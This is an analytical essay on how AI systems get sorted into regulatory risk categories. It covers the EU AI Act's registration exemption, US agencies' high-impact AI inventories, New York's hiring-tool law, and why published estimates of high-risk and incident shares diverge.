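In November 2025 the Commission proposed that providers who use the exit should no longer have to register their systems. The Council of the EU published slides on the proposal that call the burden of registration "not justified for AI systems that are not high-risk". This assumes that providers have classified their systems correctly, which the register exists partly to let others check.

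*AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, describes a joint letter in which 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals asked legislators to reject the proposal. They warned that the Act could turn into self-regulation and cited the Commission's own estimate that a company would save about €100 by not registering.

Legislators kept the registration, but the European Union's amending regulation removed two items from the form. One was "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption (the original wording, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*). The other was the list of member states where the provider offers the system. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, the form still includes the provider's details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition or conditions the provider relies on.

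The summary was the most useful part for anyone checking from outside. Suppose two vendors each register a tool that "organises CV information for recruiters" under condition (d), but one tool copies dates into a table and the other puts the longest-serving candidates at the top. Their entries would now look the same. An inspector in Madrid also can't tell from an entry whether the tool is on sale in Spain.

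The non-public entries for exempt police and migration systems contain even less, because Article 49, as the European Commission publishes it, doesn't require them to state the condition for the exemption. The article also still requires point 9 of the form, although that point no longer exists.

Authorities can demand a provider's full written assessment, but they first have to choose which providers to check. Under Article 80 of the Act, an authority can re-examine a system that its provider has declared not high-risk, and the provider faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The German Chamber wants companies that document their systems openly and in good faith to be able to rely on their own assessment, with penalties only for deliberate misrepresentation. Article 80 already partly does this, though it's less clear whether a provider that made an honest mistake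 could still be fined for breaching the high-risk duties.

Customers are another check. Osborne Clarke warns providers that customers will not buy a system if they disagree with its classification. A bank with a large legal department may well refuse a credit tool whose provider claims it is exempt, but a bakery probably won't check the claim.

### Is the AI the "principal basis" for the decision?

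American federal agencies also classify their own AI uses. Under President Biden, they had to flag uses that affected people's rights or safety. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that this covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes, while the Trump administration's high-impact label covers AI that is "the principal basis" for them. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum also used the "principal basis" test to define rights-impacting AI, but its list of uses presumed to qualify relied on the broader test, which gave agencies more reason to flag a tool that only influenced a decision.

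The difference matters most for tools that select what a person looks at. Suppose software sorts 3,000 tips to a police force by urgency, and officers read the top 300 and decide what to do about each. The software is not the principal basis for any of those 300 decisions, but it largely determines that nobody reads the other 2,700. An agency would have to flag the software under the broader test but could argue that it doesn't have to under the narrower one.

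Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, calls the phrase an "extremely narrow" definition in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the phrase may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question is easier to answer, but it would also cover a spellchecker used on a decision letter, so agencies would need a list of exceptions and would argue over what belongs on it.

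The reporting rules add work for an agency that labels an AI use high-impact. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, from the White House budget office (OMB), lets each agency decide whether a use is high-impact. If an agency answers yes for a system in full operation, the form adds nine questions on topics such as testing, independent review and appeals. An agency can waive a required safeguard, but it must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish its reasons. An agency that decides a use isn't high-impact avoids both the extra questions and the waiver requirements.

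### The 2025 inventory

OMB collects the agencies' answers in a public inventory, which leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The inventory includes uses still in development and uses that agencies have retired, which make up roughly 9% of entries.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported uses | 1,757 or about 2,130 | 3,611 |
| Uses with the risk label | 351 | 445 |
| Share with the label | 16.5% | 12.3% |
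| Presumed high-impact, but the agency decided otherwise | Not a category | 110 |
| Share with the label, counting those 110 | | 15.4% |
| Uses at NASA | 18 | 425 |

The two totals for 2024 give very different growth rates. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* starts from 1,757 and reports growth of 105%. Brookings reports 69%, which implies a starting total of about 2,130. The lower total probably comes from an early release, before some agencies had filed everything. The 351 flagged uses can be compared only with the larger total, where they make up the 16.5% that Brookings reports. They would be 20% of the lower one. The sources also give different numbers of agencies, 56 in Government Executive and 41 in Brookings.

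By Brookings' figures, NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. Without NASA, growth would be about 51%. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI hadn't changed much, but that it had started to list research projects it had left out before. OMB exempts basic and applied research unless, for example, the aim is to build something for the agency's own use, so agencies also have to decide which research is exempt.

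NASA's new entries also lowered the share of uses labelled high-impact. NASA gave that label to one of its 425 uses, after deciding that three it had first thought might qualify did not. The Department of Veterans Affairs labelled 215 of its 367 uses (59%) high-impact, compared with about 7% across the rest of the government. Some of that gap must reflect the department's work, since it runs hospitals. But the Department of Health and Human Services, which reported more uses than any other agency, labelled very few of them high-impact, according to FedScoop.

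Brookings found that more than 85% of the operational uses labelled high-impact lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing the risks.

### Measuring the effect of the new definition

The share of flagged uses fell by about four percentage points between the two inventories. To find out how much of this came from relabelling, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years under the same agency and name. Of the 207 flagged in 2024, 32 lost the flag. Eight others that had not been flagged gained it, including some for health care billing and diagnosis.

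Statisticians who count deaths face the same problem whenever the international list of causes changes. They code one set of deaths under both the old list and the new one, then divide the new count for each cause by the old count to get the comparability ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the change made no difference to the total. When the United States moved to the tenth revision of the list, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD-9 and ICD-10*, found a ratio of about 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia. Published deaths from these diseases therefore appeared to drop by almost a third, mostly because the rules for choosing the cause had changed.

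For the matched AI uses, the calculation is:

comparability ratio = (175 + 8) / (175 + 32) = 183 / 207 = 0.88

The new label therefore covers about 12% fewer of the same uses than the old flags did. Adjusting the 445 labels of 2025 for this difference gives an estimate of roughly 503 uses that agencies would have flagged under the old system, which raises the share from 12.3% to 13.9%. Leaving out NASA as well brings it to 15.8%, close to the 16.5% of 2024. On this estimate, agencies' mix of riskier and safer uses barely changed, and most of the apparent fall came from the new label and NASA's reporting.

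This correction is rough. Coders in a mortality study apply both lists to identical records, whereas some of these systems may have changed during the year. The ratio also assumes that agencies treated new uses as they treated the old ones. And the comparison omits 144 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024 because Brookings couldn't match them. Agencies may have retired some and renamed others. Permanent identifiers would show which, but OMB lets agencies delete the identifier column from the inventories they publish, and some agencies don't maintain identifiers at all. OMB could have avoided much of the uncertainty by asking agencies to apply both definitions for one year.

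### Labels that disappeared near the deadline

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to put the required safeguards in place for their high-impact uses or stop those uses. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around that time. Some added detail, and in some cases agencies removed the high-impact label.

The timing looks suspicious, because an agency that removed a label just before the deadline escaped the safeguards, but it doesn't prove that agencies removed labels for that reason. OMB had told agencies to update their inventories as the deadline approached, and a deadline often prompts people to read a definition properly for the first time. FedScoop doesn't report how many labels agencies removed, so nobody can compare that number with how many they added.

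The 110 uses in the new category are a better subject for study, because in each case the agency has admitted that the use is on the presumed list but decided that it doesn't qualify. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies gave the same reason, that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also cited this reason for more than half of the 32 downgraded uses, which included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. One of the 32 triages threats at FBI field offices, a task much like sorting the imaginary police force's 3,000 tips.

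At least 78 of the 110 uses are not among the 32 that were downgraded. Some of the others may be new systems with no earlier label to compare.

### New York's hiring law

When an agency decides that a listed use isn't high-impact, the inventory at least records the decision. Under New York City's hiring-tool law, an employer can decide that its tool falls outside the category without telling anybody. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish the results and notify candidates.

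The city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several is not covered, and it doesn't have to file that assessment anywhere.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. This could mean that most employers were breaking the law, that most didn't use the regulated tools, or that most had decided their tools weren't covered. An outsider can't tell which of these is true, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

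Wright and colleagues also found that nearly all the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, and American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to conclude that its tool was outside the law and leave the audit unpublished.

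A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), suggests that employers' discretion is only part of the problem. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also rang the city's helpline with test questions about hiring tools, and three out of four calls did not reach the right department. Because the law relies on employers to classify themselves and on applicants to complain, it will turn up few cases if complaints get lost.

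### What payment does to codes

Neither the inventory nor the New York study can isolate the effect of an organisation's interest, because nobody varied the interest while holding everything else constant. A change in American hospital prices came close to doing that. Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, pays hospitals a fixed sum for each admission, depending on the patient's diagnosis code. Many diagnoses have two codes, and the one for patients with complications pays more. Until 1988, hospitals could also use the higher-paying code for anyone aged 70 or over. Officials then dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices, which widened the price gap between the two codes much more for some diagnoses than for others.

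*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) used these differences to study the reform, which led to large price changes for 43% of Medicare admissions. Hospitals moved more patients into the higher code where the reward for it had grown most, a practice known as upcoding, and for-profit hospitals did this most. Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more of these patients or treated them more intensively, so the higher payments mainly changed how hospitals coded patients.

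*Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (Silverman and Skinner, 2004) also found differences by ownership. From 1989 to 1996, the share of cases of pneumonia and similar infections billed under the highest-paying code rose by 10 percentage points in non-profit hospitals, 23 in for-profit hospitals, and 37 in hospitals that became for-profit during the period.

Hospitals gain from the higher category, but AI providers and agencies gain from the lower one, so the same incentive would push their labels down. The incentive may also be weaker for a provider, because it classifies a system once and could lose customers if it gets the answer wrong, while a hospital earns a little more on each of thousands of patients.

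Upcoding can happen without a false record. A complication may go unrecorded when it makes no difference to the bill, but once it is worth money, someone has a reason to look for it in the notes. Self-classification can go wrong in much the same way, even if every statement in the assessment is true. A company lawyer who hopes that condition (d) applies may stop reading the draft guidelines after finding a suitable example.

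### Interest or honest doubt?

American agencies kept about 85% of the matched flags, even though the new definition was narrower, the label created real work, and the administration wanted them to adopt AI faster. Agencies that only wanted to avoid paperwork could probably have removed many more.

Most of the changes did go in one direction, with 32 labels lost and eight gained. Random inconsistency, like that of the coders in the experiments on agreement, should produce about as many changes each way. If each of the 40 changes had been equally likely to add or remove a label, 32 or more removals would occur about once in 10,000 tries. So something other than random inconsistency was reducing the number of labels. Either a narrower definition or self-interest would have that effect, and the matched figures can't separate the two.

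There is also evidence that organisations sometimes err on the side of caution. Veterans Affairs lists a call-centre voice bot as high-impact, a label many agencies might not have given it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories, and two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. These agencies gained nothing by listing too much. In the EU, where a wrong exemption can bring a fine, a nervous provider may put a harmless tool in the high-risk tier, and the public would then face higher prices or go without some products.

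An organisation's self-interest probably affects its sorting most where the wording is vague, the label is burdensome and nobody records the uses it excludes. New York's law meets all three conditions. The federal inventory meets the first two, but agencies must show which uses they have excluded despite a presumption that they belong in the category. The EU's rule will fall somewhere in between once it applies, because the register will show who claimed an exemption and under which condition, but no longer why.

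OMB could test this with the data it already collects. The nine extra questions apply only to uses in full operation, so if agencies remove labels to avoid this work, they should have removed more from those uses than from pilots. Hospitals similarly shifted codes most where the price gap had grown most. Officials from a different agency could then reclassify the 110 excluded uses and a sample of the 445 labelled ones, without seeing the original answers. If they restored many labels among the 110 and removed few among the 445, that would suggest that self-interest influenced the original labels. Frequent changes in both groups would suggest that the definition is too vague to apply consistently.

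## Why do estimates of the number of risky uses differ so much?

Brookings could partly correct the American figures because more than 1,000 uses appeared in both years' inventories. The EU has no such list yet because providers don't have to register high-risk systems until December 2027. Researchers have therefore had to estimate how much AI the high-risk tier covers, and their estimates range from 5% to 58%.

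The law's cost depends on the share of AI systems that count as high-risk. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports a dispute between the European Commission and Ben Mueller, who had published a much higher cost estimate. They disagreed about the cost per system, because Mueller included a quality management system and the Commission assumed that most companies already had one. But Mueller said the debate was ultimately about what fraction of systems would count as high-risk.

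### Five estimates

The Commission estimated in 2021 that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Legislators hadn't yet settled the list of high-risk uses, so the Commission didn't count applications but reasoned that a tier meant for exceptional circumstances would have to be small. It used the estimate to calculate the total cost of compliance. It expected companies to invest up to €65 billion in AI in the EU in 2025 and thought compliance would add 4% to 5%, or about €3 billion if every application had to comply. With 5% to 15% of applications in the tier, the total would be €100 million to €500 million. On the same reasoning, every extra ten percentage points would add about €300 million.

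In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, a letter from a member of the European Parliament, Voss (2022) questions the share of AI uses classed as high-risk, given there as 10%, and objects that the definition of high-risk is broad.

The first rival figure came from the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), in which a group of European AI associations asked 113 startups in six countries which tier their flagship product would fall into. Between 33% and 50% of the products came out as high-risk. About a third of the startups had not looked at the Act before the survey. The startups also had a reason to choose the higher tier, because the associations were using the survey to argue for lighter rules. A provider that classifies a product for the regulator has a reason to choose a lower tier.

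appliedAI (2023), in *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, used cases instead of a survey. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, took 106 systems from a public library of examples, with between 8 and 14 from each of ten business functions such as purchasing and human resources. It checked each system against the drafts of the law and found 19 high-risk, 44 low-risk, 42 unclear and one possibly prohibited. The high-risk share was therefore 18%, or 58% if all the unclear cases turned out to be high-risk.

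In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and colleagues had computer scientists and lawyers sort a national list of German AI products and projects, using the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act. They found that the Act would regulate about 30% of the products and projects.

The most recent estimate, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), covers 628 German startups. The institute, a non-profit subsidiary of appliedAI, had a language model search each startup's website and describe what its products do, which produced 2,451 uses. Five language models then voted on the tier of each use, and two human reviewers checked the results. The institute gave each startup the tier of its riskiest use. It couldn't classify 69 startups. It rated 142 of the other 559 (25.4%) as high-risk, 147 as having only transparency duties,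 and 270 as low-risk.

| Estimate | Unit | Sample | Who chose the tier | High-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Applications | None | Nobody | 5% to 15% |
| *AI Act Impact Survey*, 2022 | Flagship products | 113 startups | The startups | 33% to 50% |
| appliedAI, 2023 | Systems | 106 business systems | appliedAI | 18% to 58% |
| Hauer and colleagues, 2023 | Products and projects | A German national list | Computer scientists and lawyers | About 30% regulated |
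| appliedAI Institute, 2026 | Startups | 559 German startups | Language models, then two reviewers | 25.4% |

The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate doesn't hold for German startups and recommends that the EU revisit it. The institute's figure of 25.4% is well above the Commission's 15%, but the two figures measure different things.

### Where the unclear cases go

The 2023 study kept its unclear cases in the total, while the 2026 study left them out. Applying each rule to both sets of data changes which one looks riskier:

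| Treatment of unclear cases | 106 systems (2023) | 628 startups (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not high-risk | 17.9% | 22.6% |
| Leave them out | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| Count them as high-risk | 57.5% | 33.6% |

The share falls from about 30% to 25% if both studies leave out their unclear cases, but the published figures rise from 18% to 25.4%.

All three rules can bias the estimate. Leaving out the unclear cases assumes that they divide between the tiers in the same way as the clear ones. This may be wrong, since cases are often unclear because they are close to the high-risk boundary. For example, one of the institute's unclassified startups makes software that predicts how batteries will behave. The software could be high-risk if it has a safety function in a power grid or a regulated product, but the website doesn't give enough detail to tell.

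The two studies also called cases unclear for different reasons. In 2026 the institute mostly lacked facts about the product, while in 2023 appliedAI often knew what the system did but not what the law meant. For example, software that predicts when a machine will need repair usually isn't part of the machine, so appliedAI couldn't tell whether it was a "safety component". It also couldn't tell whether a bank that must by law look for money laundering does so "on behalf of" the police.

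appliedAI thought that nervous companies would treat doubtful systems as high-risk, which would push the share towards 58%. In its discussions with the EU institutions, however, it heard that most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower tier. So the same 42 systems could push the share towards either end of the range.

Coders also differ in how readily they call a system unclear. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) combines appliedAI's 106 systems with 535 that Hauer's team had classified. About one in ten of the 641, or roughly 64, is unclear. If the 42 systems that appliedAI had called unclear kept that label, Hauer's team left only about 4% of its systems unclear, against appliedAI's 40%. Some of that gap may exist because Hauer's team had better descriptions or easier cases, but a tenfold difference probably also reflects different habits.

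### Which systems get into the sample

appliedAI chose about the same number of systems from each business function, whether or not companies use AI equally in all of them. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, against none of the 14 in marketing and sales. Without human resources, the high-risk share would have been 10 of 96, or 10%, which is inside the Commission's range. If appliedAI had included 20 human resources systems with the same mix, the share would have been 24%.

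The 2023 sample also left out most AI built for a single industry, such as medical devices. Hauer's list included many such systems, which is probably one reason for its higher figure. In the combined database, 147 systems come under EU product law, and only 75 match the list of sensitive uses that is now Annex III. The institute warns that the large number of medical devices may be due to the sample.

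None of the samples represents AI in general. Startups entered the 2026 study by applying for a place in a national directory or being nominated by a partner, often an investor. They had to be young German companies with AI at their core. The study therefore excludes both the police forces and benefit offices that build their own systems and the ordinary companies that use AI for routine work, such as sorting email.

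The law changed between studies too. appliedAI counted a cybersecurity system at an energy organisation as high-risk under the Commission's draft, but noted that the Council's version of November 2022 would exempt it. It also counted a system that recognises bank customers by their voices, which the final Act probably excludes as an identity check. The 2026 study used the final Act but didn't apply the exit rule in Article 6(3), because there was no official guidance on it. The study could therefore have counted a startup that sells only the copier as high-risk even if the law exempts it.

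### One risky use makes a risky startup

The Commission's figure was the share of applications that were high-risk, but the institute's was the share of startups with at least one high-risk application. A startup with one high-risk application and three harmless ones counts as high-risk, so the share of startups is normally larger than the share of applications.

The startups in the 2026 study had 3.9 uses each on average (2,451 / 628). Suppose that every startup had exactly that many, and that each use had the same independent probability *p* of being high-risk. A startup would then have no high-risk use with probability (1 − *p*)^3.9, so the share of startups with at least one would be:

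1 − (1 − *p*)^3.9 = 0.254, which gives *p* = 0.072

On these assumptions, about 7% of uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. The entire gap between 25.4% and the Commission's estimate could come from counting different units.

The share of uses that are high-risk is probably above 7%, because that figure unrealistically assumes that a startup's uses are independent of one another. A startup that sells a CV ranker is likely to sell other hiring tools as well, such as one that scores interviews. The more high-risk uses are concentrated in the same startups, the more of them it takes for 25.4% of startups to have at least one. The 559 classified startups would have about 2,180 uses at the average rate. If each of the 142 startups with a high-risk use had only one, the share would be 6.5%, so 7% is close to the lowest possible value. If everything those 142 startups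 sell were high-risk, the share would be about 25%.

The institute could settle this by publishing the tiers of all 2,451 uses, but neither the study nor its annexes lists them. The best substitute is the 2024 database, which counts individual systems rather than uses. Almost three in ten of its 641 systems are high-risk, about twice the top of the Commission's range. But according to the institute's page on the database, the classifications date from 2023 and don't reflect the exit rule, and the database is skewed towards Germany and industry.

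The Commission's estimate therefore looks too low for the kinds of systems that people put on lists of notable AI. It may still be right for AI applications as a whole, since nobody has sampled the ordinary ones. The Commission also multiplied its estimated share of high-risk applications by total spending, so its cost estimate assumes that these applications cost about as much to develop as others.

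Classifying each startup by its riskiest use also magnifies mistakes. If a coder wrongly labelled only 2% of harmless uses as high-risk, about 8% of startups with 3.9 harmless uses would have at least one false label. The language models in the 2026 study made this kind of error. Before human review, they put 197 of the 559 startups (35%) in the high-risk tier. The reviewers moved 55 of those down and none up.

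That review may have missed high-risk uses that the models had called harmless, because the reviewers were checking labels the models had already assigned. It's also unclear how many uses they read. The institute says in one place that experts reviewed every classification, and in another that the reviewers worked on "600-plus use cases", which sounds like one for each startup.

### Incidents

Counts of AI failures have the same problems. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reports 233 incidents for 2024 from the AI Incident Database, or about 19 a month. The Commission reviewed 3,791 incidents from the OECD's monitor over 17 months from January 2024, or about 223 a month. The OECD's rate is more than eleven times as high, though both collections draw heavily on the news and cover overlapping periods.

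Estimates differ partly because databases collect events in different ways. People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs to an existing one. The OECD's software searches the news and groups the articles automatically, so it can find more events but is also more likely to include weak ones. The two also use different definitions. The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's monitor also covers hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm.

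Estimates can differ greatly depending on how reports are merged into incidents. Suppose that criminals fake a video of a well-known doctor to sell useless pills, post it on 40 web pages in six countries, and prompt 300 news articles. This could count as one incident (by campaign), six (by country), 40 (by web page) or 300 (by article). None of these counts is wrong, but none measures how many people bought the pills. If an editor merges the reports by campaign and a program merges them by country, the program's total is six times as high even if both have found every article.

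A total can also change when the number of actual incidents hasn't. If journalists become more interested in chatbots, more incidents reach the databases. If editors have less time, they may add fewer incidents or merge them less carefully.

The share of incidents in each category depends on whether an incident can be counted in more than one. In the comparison by Rao and colleagues, the seven shares for the AI Incident Database add up to 100%, so each incident counted only once, even if it did two kinds of harm. Counting such incidents under both kinds would have raised both shares without any new incidents.

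### Emotional support from chatbots

The number of people who use chatbots for emotional support matters to regulators because the Commission is still deciding what to do about AI companions. Published figures range from under 1% to 72%.

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were "affective", meaning that people wanted things like relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and romantic or sexual role-play together made up less than 0.5%. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and another 0.4% games and role-play. In a survey by the charity Common Sense Media the same year, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once, and about a third had used one for social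 interaction or relationships.

These figures are compatible because each is a share of a different total. Anthropic counted conversations, so a long talk about a divorce counts once. OpenAI counted messages, so the same talk counts once for every message the person sends. The survey counted people, so someone who tried a companion app for five minutes counts as much as someone who talks to one every night.

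The share of chats that are emotional can be very different from the share of users who have them. Suppose 2.9% of chats are emotional and every user has ten chats a month. If the emotional chats are spread at random, 1 − 0.971^10, or about 25%, of users have at least one that month. With 50 chats each, about 77% do. But if a small group has all the emotional chats and no other kind, only 2.9% of users do. A regulator worried about dependence would want to know which of these cases is closest to the truth, and can't learn that from the share of chats or the share of people who have ever used AI for emotional conversations.

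The populations differ too. OpenAI left out users who had said they were under 18, while the survey asked only people aged 13 to 17.

The rest of the difference comes from definitions. Anthropic's broad category is about six times as large as its narrow one, though both come from the same conversations. Someone who asks how to sleep better after a breakup might want health advice, emotional support, or both. A company that wants to reassure the public can quote the narrow figure, and a campaigner can quote the survey, without saying anything false.

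### What a count needs to come with

The statement "A quarter of German AI startups are high-risk" leaves out most of what a reader needs to compare it with another study. A more useful version would be: "Of 628 young German AI companies in a national directory, 142 had at least one use that two reviewers, checking the work of language models, placed in the high-risk tier of the AI Act. We couldn't place 69, and we didn't apply the exit rule."

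That version states the unit, the population, the rule for companies with several uses, the number of unclear cases, the coders and the version of the law. It still lacks the number of high-risk uses among all 2,451, which would let readers convert one unit into the other without assuming independence.

The institute's population count also doesn't add up. It says it started with 687 startups and removed 69 that had closed, moved or been sold, which would leave 618, not the 628 it reports. The gap of ten barely affects the result, but a reader can't tell which of the three numbers is wrong.

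Publishing the cases is even better than describing the method. Hauer and colleagues released their raw data and classifications, so someone could reclassify the same systems under the final Act and see how much the change in wording affects the results. The institute has published the code for its 2026 tool, but websites and language models change, so running the code again might not produce the same 2,451 uses.

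From December 2027 the EU's database will provide a count of high-risk systems, but it won't settle what share of AI systems are high-risk. It will list systems rather than uses, so a general tool with ten high-risk uses could be one entry, while CV rankers from ten vendors would be ten entries. It will cover Annex III but not most regulated products, which outnumbered the Annex III systems by about two to one in the 2024 database. It will also leave out almost everything in the bottom tier, so nobody will be able to calculate the high-risk share from it.

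## Can one set of categories serve lawyers, engineers and auditors at once?

When a CV ranker goes on sale in the EU, a lawyer wants to know which duties apply to it, an engineer wants to know which tests it must pass, and an auditor wants to see records of the tests. All three will call it "high-risk", though they may not mean quite the same thing by it. They can still work together, as a study of a natural history museum shows.

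### Dead birds and a shared form

Joseph Grinnell became the first director of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, in 1908. He wanted to know what limits the area where a species lives, so he needed animals from all over the state with exact records of where each was found. The people he depended on had other goals. Annie Alexander, who founded and paid for the museum, wanted to preserve a sample of Californian nature. Amateur collectors liked camping trips, trappers wanted money, and the university wanted funding and prestige.

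*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines how these people built a single collection. Grinnell gave collectors a form and strict instructions for preserving and labelling each animal and recording its habitat and time of capture. He didn't try to interest the trappers in ecology. The instructions explained how to do the job but not why, so people with no opinion on evolution could follow them. They also had to be short enough to use in the wild, where a collector might be camping and bribing a farmer to keep a saleable specimen intact.

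The museum's supporters never agreed on what it was for. When Alexander complained that the university's president valued the museum in dollars, Grinnell replied that such men "don't know any better" and that the museum was worth just as much regardless. Star and Griesemer conclude that cooperation doesn't require consensus. It does require boundary objects, which have a loose structure when several groups use them together and a tight one when a single group uses them for its own work. They found four types, and AI rules have something similar to each:

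| Type | In the museum | A possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repository: an indexed collection that each group uses for its own purposes | The stored specimens | The AI Incident Database |
| Ideal type: a description too general to match any one case exactly | The idea of a species | "High-risk" |
| Coincident boundaries: the same outline with different contents | Maps of California, with campsites for collectors and ecological zones for biologists | One CV ranker, which a lawyer describes by its purpose and an engineer by its data and error rates |
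| Standardised form | The collector's form | The registration form for the EU database |

Star and Griesemer didn't consider the list complete.

### More than a word with two readings

The idea of boundary objects became popular, and Star came to think that people were using it too freely. *19 star this is not boundary object* (2011), a sociology blog post, compares it to "risk society", a term that people at worst cite to mean only that the world is dangerous.

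In a 2010 article, also published in French as *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star pointed out that the original idea of a boundary object had three parts: different groups interpret the object differently, it fits the information and working arrangements the groups need, and people move back and forth between the loose shared version and their own precise ones. Most later writers had kept only the first part. Star added that the idea isn't useful at every scale.

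By that standard, "high-risk" is a boundary object only if it connects the work of lawyers and engineers, and it isn't enough that they understand it differently. Suppose an engineer finds that the ranker gives lower scores to applicants over 50. The category connects their work if the finding goes into a file that the lawyer reads, and the lawyer's view of the duties changes what the engineer tests next. If the finding stays in the engineer's notebook, they are using the same term without affecting each other's work.

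Bowker and Star also argue that boundary objects grow out of lasting cooperation and are most useful for understanding groups that are roughly equal. The idea fits less well where one side can impose its categories on the other, as a regulator can with a company, and as a company's lawyer may be able to with its engineers.

Bowker and Star also described larger systems, called boundary infrastructures, in which many boundary objects depend on each other. The EU's list of risky uses, registration form, database and technical standards form a system of this kind, and a change to one part can disrupt another. For example, point 9 of the registration form was deleted, but Article 49 still requires it.

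### "Safety component" in two EU laws

It is understandable that some employees in Schnitzer's study struggled with the term "safety component", because EU law has more than one definition of it.

The AI Act as first adopted defined a safety component as a part that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure would endanger people or property. Since the 2026 amendment, the part's intended purpose must include protecting health, safety or property. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 defines the term differently. The part must fulfil a safety function and be "independently placed on the market", its failure must endanger "the safety of persons" (property is not included), and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place.

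A bread slicer might use a camera and a trained model to stop the blade when a hand comes too close. This detector is a safety component under the AI Act's definition because its purpose is to prevent injuries, but it isn't one under the Machinery Regulation if the manufacturer sells it only as part of the slicer. If the manufacturer also sold the detector as a kit for older slicers, the kit would meet both definitions.

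The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation can also differ over property. Software sold separately to stop robots from crushing goods in an unstaffed warehouse could meet the AI Act's definition of a safety component because it protects property, but it wouldn't meet the Machinery Regulation's.

Each definition suits its own law. The Machinery Regulation already covers whatever is inside a machine as part of the machine, so it needs a separate term only for parts sold on their own. The AI Act has to identify the AI inside a product, whoever sells it. The Machinery Regulation still requires an outside assessment of a detector that uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", whether the detector is sold separately or built in, though the two cases fall under different entries on the same list.

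Problems arise when people move between the laws. A machinery engineer who says that the slicer has no safety component is correct, but a lawyer who relies on that answer for the AI Act will get the wrong result. The lawyer may then never reach the further conditions that determine whether the detector is high-risk. Unlike the museum's collectors and biologists, who had the same bird in front of them, the engineer and the lawyer use "safety component" for two lists of parts that only partly overlap.

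### Three studies that borrowed the MIT categories

The MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy has seven areas and 24 subdivisions. Several research teams have used it on very different material, so it is a good test of whether shared categories keep their meaning.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, looked for mentions of AI in more than 30,000 of the annual reports that American public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They then sorted 444 sentences from 50 companies by hand. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to sort harms from news articles in six countries. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked for risks that 200 of the world's largest companies acknowledge in public documents.

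| Study | What it sorted | How it used the taxonomy | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | 444 sentences | All 24 subdivisions, but only for "societal" risks | One or more |
| Allaham and colleagues | 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles | The seven areas | One |
| Saeri and colleagues | Passages from 539 documents | All 24 subdivisions | One or more |

Copyright shows how much these choices matter. One of the 24 subdivisions is the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, which covers AI that reproduces people's art, music or inventions and so undermines their livelihoods. Saeri and colleagues found it in the documents of 25 of the 100 largest companies, making it one of the five most common risks. Their examples include Walt Disney's warning that the law may not protect works made with generative AI, and Qualcomm's warning that it could lose intellectual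 property rights. Both warnings concern the company's own legal position, and neither mentions artists losing work.

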